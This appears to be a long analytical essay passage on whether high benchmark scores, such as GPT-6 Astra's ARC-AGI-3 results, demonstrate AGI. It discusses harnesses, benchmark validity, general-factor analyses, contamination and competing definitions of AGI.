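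EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two results on 28 October. Software vendors have claimed similar scores for other models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness. The run almost certainly used the public games, because ARC Prize, according to *Schema* (2026), doesn't release the others for general use. A near-perfect score on the public games proves little, since ARC Prize distributes a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

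### Did Astra's score show AGI?

At the launch where Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the company said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning the test can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize agreed with much of this. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

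When ARC Prize released its human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It treated a gap between people and machines as proof that AGI hadn't arrived, but didn't treat closing the gap as proof that it had. Those positions are consistent if passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for AGI.

If the average tester scores around 48%, matching the baseline on every level isn't necessary for general intelligence. Only a score well below ordinary people's is good evidence that a system lacks it. By that standard, a score of 0.5% was strong evidence against AGI, and 30% was much weaker evidence.

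Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is above the estimate for the average person, but the two figures come from different games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that the public games are harder. Sol's results fit the paper's description. ARC Prize has published human replays only for the public games, so outsiders can't check how an average person does on the hidden ones.

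Scores may also reflect practice on similar games, which is another reason for caution. Claude Opus 5 made the first big jump, and Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved far less over the previous Opus model on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game before making a move, because the game used common mechanics, but it did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

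Liu and colleagues found a hint of the same thing. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and compared the recordings with published runs by AI models in harnesses. People recognised a rule before it first took effect in 4% of cases, and the models did so in 7% to 11%. The models may just be better at guessing, or they may have seen more games of this kind.

ARC Prize argues that the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less. That is a good reason to take the 62.7% score more seriously than any score on the public games. But the difference in mechanics doesn't rule out training on thousands of other invented games, and ARC Prize's report on Astra includes no result from a different set of games, which might show whether such training occurred.

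ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and people a moving target and plans harder tests. It is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. Hendrycks and colleagues complained about this kind of change in criteria. Looking for new weaknesses is reasonable once a system has overcome the old ones. But few of the people who played games in San Francisco would pass a test of recursive self-improvement, so a system could fail it and still match ordinary human ability.

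ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't measure the economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition of AGI, and EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra.

### Does the harness belong to the system?

ARC Prize originally wanted to test models with as little help as possible. People came into its testing centre without a briefing, and it thought that an AGI should also cope without one. It also had evidence that a harness can add its designers' intelligence to a model's score. Researchers built harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, because the strategy it supplied for TR87 didn't help there.

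OpenAI responds that a model can't be tested without a harness to show it the game and keep a record. The official harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning, a handicap the human players didn't have. People would surely do worse too if they forgot their reasoning after every key press and had only their notes to go on. ChatGPT also retains the model's reasoning, so a test without it may be a poor guide to the product people use.

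Still, a shared harness lets ARC Prize compare companies under the same conditions, and the notes a model carries forward are open to inspection. With the adapter, OpenAI's preserved reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize, so outsiders can't see what Astra remembered or why it helped. ARC Prize continues to believe that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He admits that this creates a "potential parity issue" between companies. OpenAI's two features pass his test because they were already part of its products. The rule seems right to me for deciding what to allow, but a company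 could quietly tune a general feature on the public games, and outsiders couldn't use the rule to find out.

Astra does worse in Reynolds's experiment with damaged and missing aids. Its best score drops by 37 points without the adapter, well past the 20-point cutoff. But the cutoff may be too strict, as with the mathematician who loses her pen and paper, because remembering one's own reasoning is a normal part of human thinking.

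ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no computer to program. Testing without tools is the right comparison for a claim that a model learns as efficiently as a person, but testing with them would make more sense for a claim that it can replace office workers, who do have computers.

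A company could support a claim of generality with any harness by keeping it unchanged and testing the model on unfamiliar tasks of another kind. If Astra with the same adapter also did well on Witness, the 99.9% would seem much less likely to come from practice or tuning. A far lower score on Witness would mean that the adapter or the model was fitted too closely to ARC-AGI-3.

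## Does a high score show general intelligence? Studies of what benchmarks measure

Since the 1950s, psychologists have relied on comparisons like the one between ARC-AGI-3 and Witness. They check whether people who do well on a test of some ability also do well at other things that ability should help with.

### Four kinds of validity evidence

Content validity depends on whether the items cover all the important parts of an ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Students take it without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made only of AIME problems wouldn't show whether a model can handle large numbers.

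Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of mathematics problems. If both measure mathematical reasoning, a model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other.

A test has discriminant validity if its scores correlate less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. If MATH scores predicted history trivia scores as well as they predicted FrontierMath scores, MATH might measure general skill at taking benchmarks rather than mathematical reasoning.

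Testing criterion validity requires comparing scores with an outcome outside the test, such as comparing students' algebra marks with whether they later pass calculus. The builders of the invented suite could check whether systems that pass its planning test also run real projects well.

Discriminant evidence is hard to find even for benchmarks of paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, including GDPval. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. After Zhu adjusted for release date, they didn't form a separate group under a rule fixed in advance. GDPval may still measure work, because the same abilities may help with both science questions and office tasks. Only 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) had all 12 scores, so the analysis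 could have missed a small difference.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues studied how often researchers provide this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance, then 29 experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, an expert answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors made.

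| Feature of the benchmark paper | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses a model judge for at least some scores | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in comparisons | 16.0% |

The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also report that 27% used convenience samples, meaning items that were easy to get hold of. (Another passage suggests that 12.3% relied on such samples entirely and a further 27% in part.)

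The reviewers often disagreed. When two of them independently coded the same 46 papers, their average kappa was 0.52, assuming that every possible answer was equally likely by chance. That corresponds to 76% agreement on a yes/no question. Other reviewers might have counted noticeably more or fewer contested definitions, but they are very unlikely to have found statistical tests in most of the papers.

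The review makes eight recommendations: define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for leaks, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. As an example, Bean and colleagues apply them to GSM8K, the arithmetic problems that also appear in the AGI Score. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid when the GSM8K paper extends the claim to logical reasoning. A claim of AGI is much broader still. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released outside the conferences, so its percentages may not apply to the suites used to support most claims of AGI.

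### A 960-line program with an above-average IQ

IQ tests have far better validity evidence than most AI benchmarks. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor, g, predicts people's education, job performance and health. A few number puzzles can be informative about a person because people who solve them tend to do well at many other things.

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program that beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests but could do nothing else. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work, and it had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. Given the series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it tried a few standard patterns until one fitted. (Each number is twice the previous one minus one, so the next is 65.) It used the word list for questions about missing prefixes and suffixes. For question types it couldn't attempt,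 Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing.

IQ tests are as valid for people as they were before the program, but the evidence for their validity came from people, who can't solve these puzzles without abilities that are useful elsewhere. Similarly, a vocabulary test partly measures the skill of working out words from context, because someone who knows many words has probably learned a lot of them that way. A program with a word list can score well without that skill.

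Sanghi and Dowe's example means that researchers have to establish what a score predicts for machines, even if they already know what it predicts for people. It isn't evidence that today's language models lack intelligence, since they can do far more than Sanghi and Dowe's program. A person at the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, the level at which the AGI Score gives full marks for induction, probably reasons well in many situations, but testers would need to check whether a system with the same score does too. Kearns goes further and argues that researchers can't apply a whole theory of human abilities, such as CHC, to machines without distorting the theory.

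### One factor behind most of the scores

Language models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, and this pattern is even stronger than it is among people taking different tests. In human test batteries, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, typically accounts for 40–60% of it. Krakauer found that it accounts for 90% among 19 language models on five benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's first component accounts for 79%. The last two studies used scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, so they aren't independent confirmations.

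One underlying ability would explain these correlations, but so would steady progress on many separate skills. Suppose release date accounts for half the variation in scores on each of two tests, and nothing connects the other half. The tests then have a correlation of 0.5 across all models, but no correlation among models released on the same day. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. Removing the time trend reduced the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In this small sample, progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor, but far from all of it. In Zhu's larger sample, adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for that drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points.

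Overlap between tests could explain much of the rest. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each mental test draws on many small processes and that different tests share some of them. If there were 1,000 unrelated processes and each test used a random 500, any two tests would share about 250. If every process counted equally, the two tests' scores would have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no single ability affected every test. Language models also learn from much the same internet text, and developers try to improve their results on all the popular benchmarks at once.

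Even if a single ability caused the correlations, that wouldn't show how much of it any model had. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that they all lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI Score. If every model scored zero, the memory test would have no variation to analyse, and the other tests could still produce a strong general factor.

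Krakauer proposes judging progress towards AGI from these correlations, by whether a single component comes to explain performance on every task. Instead, that component's share of the variation fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. But the second period has only four models, and with so few, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. The criterion is also doubtful, because if every model could do everything, a general factor would have no differences to explain.

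### Separating ability from size

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a general factor might mostly reflect size. In a master's thesis, Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, tried to separate size from ability. He used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The puzzles include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and keeping track of shuffled objects.

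In his "structured capabilities model", each language model has several hidden abilities. Each ability depends on the logarithm of the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), plus something that size doesn't explain. The expected score on a group of puzzles is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(x − β))).

Here x is a weighted mix of the abilities, with an error term for the quirks of that group. The number c is the score from guessing, β is the difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. On yes/no puzzles, c is 50%, so a model with x equal to β should score 75%.

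A plain average gives the same result to a model that is good at counting and one that is good at sarcasm. A scaling law that uses only size gives the same prediction for any two models of equal size. Kearns's approach can tell the models apart in both cases.

An ordinary factor analysis of the data found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size, but most of the change seems to come from the S-shaped curve. A version he tested with the curve but no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Including size improved the two measures that balance fit against complexity but worsened the other measures of fit.

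Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one group of puzzles at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and using the weaker models' scores on the missing group to predict the scores of the strongest fifth. The average squared error was 3.56 using model size alone, 1.47 using an existing method based on principal components, and 1.16 using the structured model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one group of puzzles.

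Unlike the thesis, Zhu compared separate factors with a plain average. On the four economic benchmarks, the average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in the score that Zhu left out, while three separate factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically reliable with the linear methods that predicted best, but the average did better with tree-based methods. A plain average is therefore a decent summary of which models do better on tests like these. Neither study compared its factors with performance outside the benchmarks, so neither provides criterion evidence for the abilities it estimates.

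### When the test is in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include test items or closely related material. Even a small amount can make a gate easier to pass. If a system with a true success rate of 80% has memorised 4 of the 20 planning items, it needs only 14 of the other 16 to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 21% to 35%.

Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour numbering and Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench both raised suspicions of contamination. Bean and colleagues cite a test in which models performed significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K. They think contamination is the likely reason, although new questions can also be harder than intended. Kearns cites other studies in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores sharply. A fall like this could come from memorisation or a fragile method of solving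 the problems, and either would weaken a claim of general ability.

Contamination may matter less for ranking models than for deciding whether a model has passed a test. When Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination from a price index based on benchmark scores, the ranking of models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The removed benchmarks may have differed in other ways, so contamination may not explain the whole change.

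Besides keeping items private, benchmark builders can use a program to generate new ones for each test. Bean and colleagues also recommend a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text in the benchmark's files that developers can search for in their training data. This detects direct copies but not paraphrases. None of these measures fully prevents researchers from gradually fitting their methods to a popular benchmark by keeping the techniques that raise scores and dropping the rest. This can happen even if they never train on any of its items.

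### The case for breadth

Even if every benchmark has flaws, defenders of broad suites can argue that success on many different benchmarks is stronger evidence of general intelligence than success on one. Krakauer describes a similar argument that Bubeck and colleagues made in 2023, when they saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4's ability to solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Leaked answers might explain a good result in one field, but they are a less plausible explanation for good results in four unrelated fields.

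Passing several tests can be very strong evidence of general intelligence if the tests are unlike each other. Suppose a system with general intelligence passes each of five tests 90% of the time, a system without it passes each 50% of the time, and the results are otherwise independent. If the probability that a system has general intelligence is 20% before testing, passing all five raises it to 83%. But if systems without general intelligence pass all five tests half the time and none the other half, because familiarity with the same internet text helps on all of them, the probability rises only to 23%.

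Zhu's predictions are some of the best evidence for breadth, because a model's results on 11 benchmarks helped to predict its result on another. However, release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation on the economic benchmarks, and the tests used to predict each of these included the other three economic benchmarks. The result supports generalising to another benchmark of much the same kind. It would also be expected under Reynolds's rival explanation for broad success, that a system copes only with short tasks in familiar formats.

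### Abilities that persist and support one another

These correlations compare different models, so they don't show whether the abilities inside a single system work together. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds argues that general intelligence requires them to. He borrows the term "homeostatic property cluster", which philosophers use to explain biological species. Reproduction and common ancestry keep a species' traits together, though with exceptions and unclear cases. Similarly, a person whose working memory suffers under stress can compensate by focusing attention or relying on long-term knowledge. A system could do well on all ten parts of the AGI Score without any such mechanisms.

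To test this, Reynolds would disturb the system, for example by adding delays or removing its aids, and compare its ten scores before and after. If r is the average correlation between the two sets of scores (calculated with a standard correction), the profile stability index is

(1 + r) / 2.

The index has some odd properties. If every score fell by half, the index would still be 1, because the correlation would still be 1. A profile uncorrelated with the original would get 0.5. The index couldn't be calculated for an ideal AGI that scored 100% in everything, because the correlation is undefined when scores don't vary.

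Reynolds also describes a more direct experiment, weakening one ability to see which others suffer. If a system's reasoning got much worse but its planning didn't, its planning score probably didn't depend on reasoning. He acknowledges that this is hard to do when testers can't alter the system's internals. Defenders of breadth could also object to making persistence a requirement. A person who can't form new memories may still reason well about many subjects, and it would be strange to say she has no general intelligence.

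### Real work as the test

Hawkins prefers to test systems on real work. Good performance in a job is more direct evidence that a system can do that job than a puzzle score is. Testing on real work also makes it harder to ignore the parts of work that benchmarks leave out, such as deciding what to do. Hawkins grades tasks by how much they leave the system to decide. At the lowest level, the tester specifies the problem and what the solution should include. At the highest, the tester names only a general field, and the system has to find a problem worth solving.

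His proposals also deal with contamination. In one, developers train a system only on material from before the Bitcoin white paper, then see whether it can produce equivalent research from the same earlier sources. In another, they remove a subject from the training text in one language and ask the system to write a textbook on it in that language. A third puts the system in a simulated office, where the rules in the job manual sometimes conflict, and checks whether it asks for more information or refers the case to a manager.

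These would be informative tests, but Hawkins doesn't report trying them. Training a large model from scratch for each cutoff date would be very expensive, and experts would still have to decide whether the model's research was equivalent to the original. The simulated office is also the kind of synthetic task Hawkins distrusts, though it resembles a real job more than a grid puzzle does. Success in one office wouldn't establish how the system would do in another profession, so a claim of generality would still need tests in a range of professions.

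### Fixing the definition first

More evidence may not resolve a dispute between people who mean different things by AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that they need to settle on a definition before judging a claim. The proposed framework scores candidate definitions on five criteria and identifies who wrote each one, who stands to gain from it, who certifies and checks the result, and who may change the definition later. OpenAI's former agreement with Microsoft illustrates why this matters.

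Aguilera Briones uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the framework on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The result depends on what a definition of AGI counts as an achievement.

| What the definition counts | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | yes |
| Replacement of human labour | undecided without evidence that this has happened |
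| Position in a scheme of capabilities | no |
| Profile on human-style ability tests | no |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | no |
| Nothing (the position rejects a yes/no verdict) | no verdict |

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so other people might reach different verdicts, and he acknowledges that the work needs independent testing. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The best ARC-AGI competition entry in 2025 scored 24% on the private puzzles, but that was well before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, so the verdict on learning new skills needs to be reassessed.

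Fixing a definition of AGI in advance would stop a company from switching to whichever one its newest model satisfies. The chosen definition could still be a poor one, and the framework isn't meant to identify a single correct definition. Even if everyone agreed that AGI means replacing human labour, a company would still have to show that its system had done so, and a high score on a test suite wouldn't be enough.
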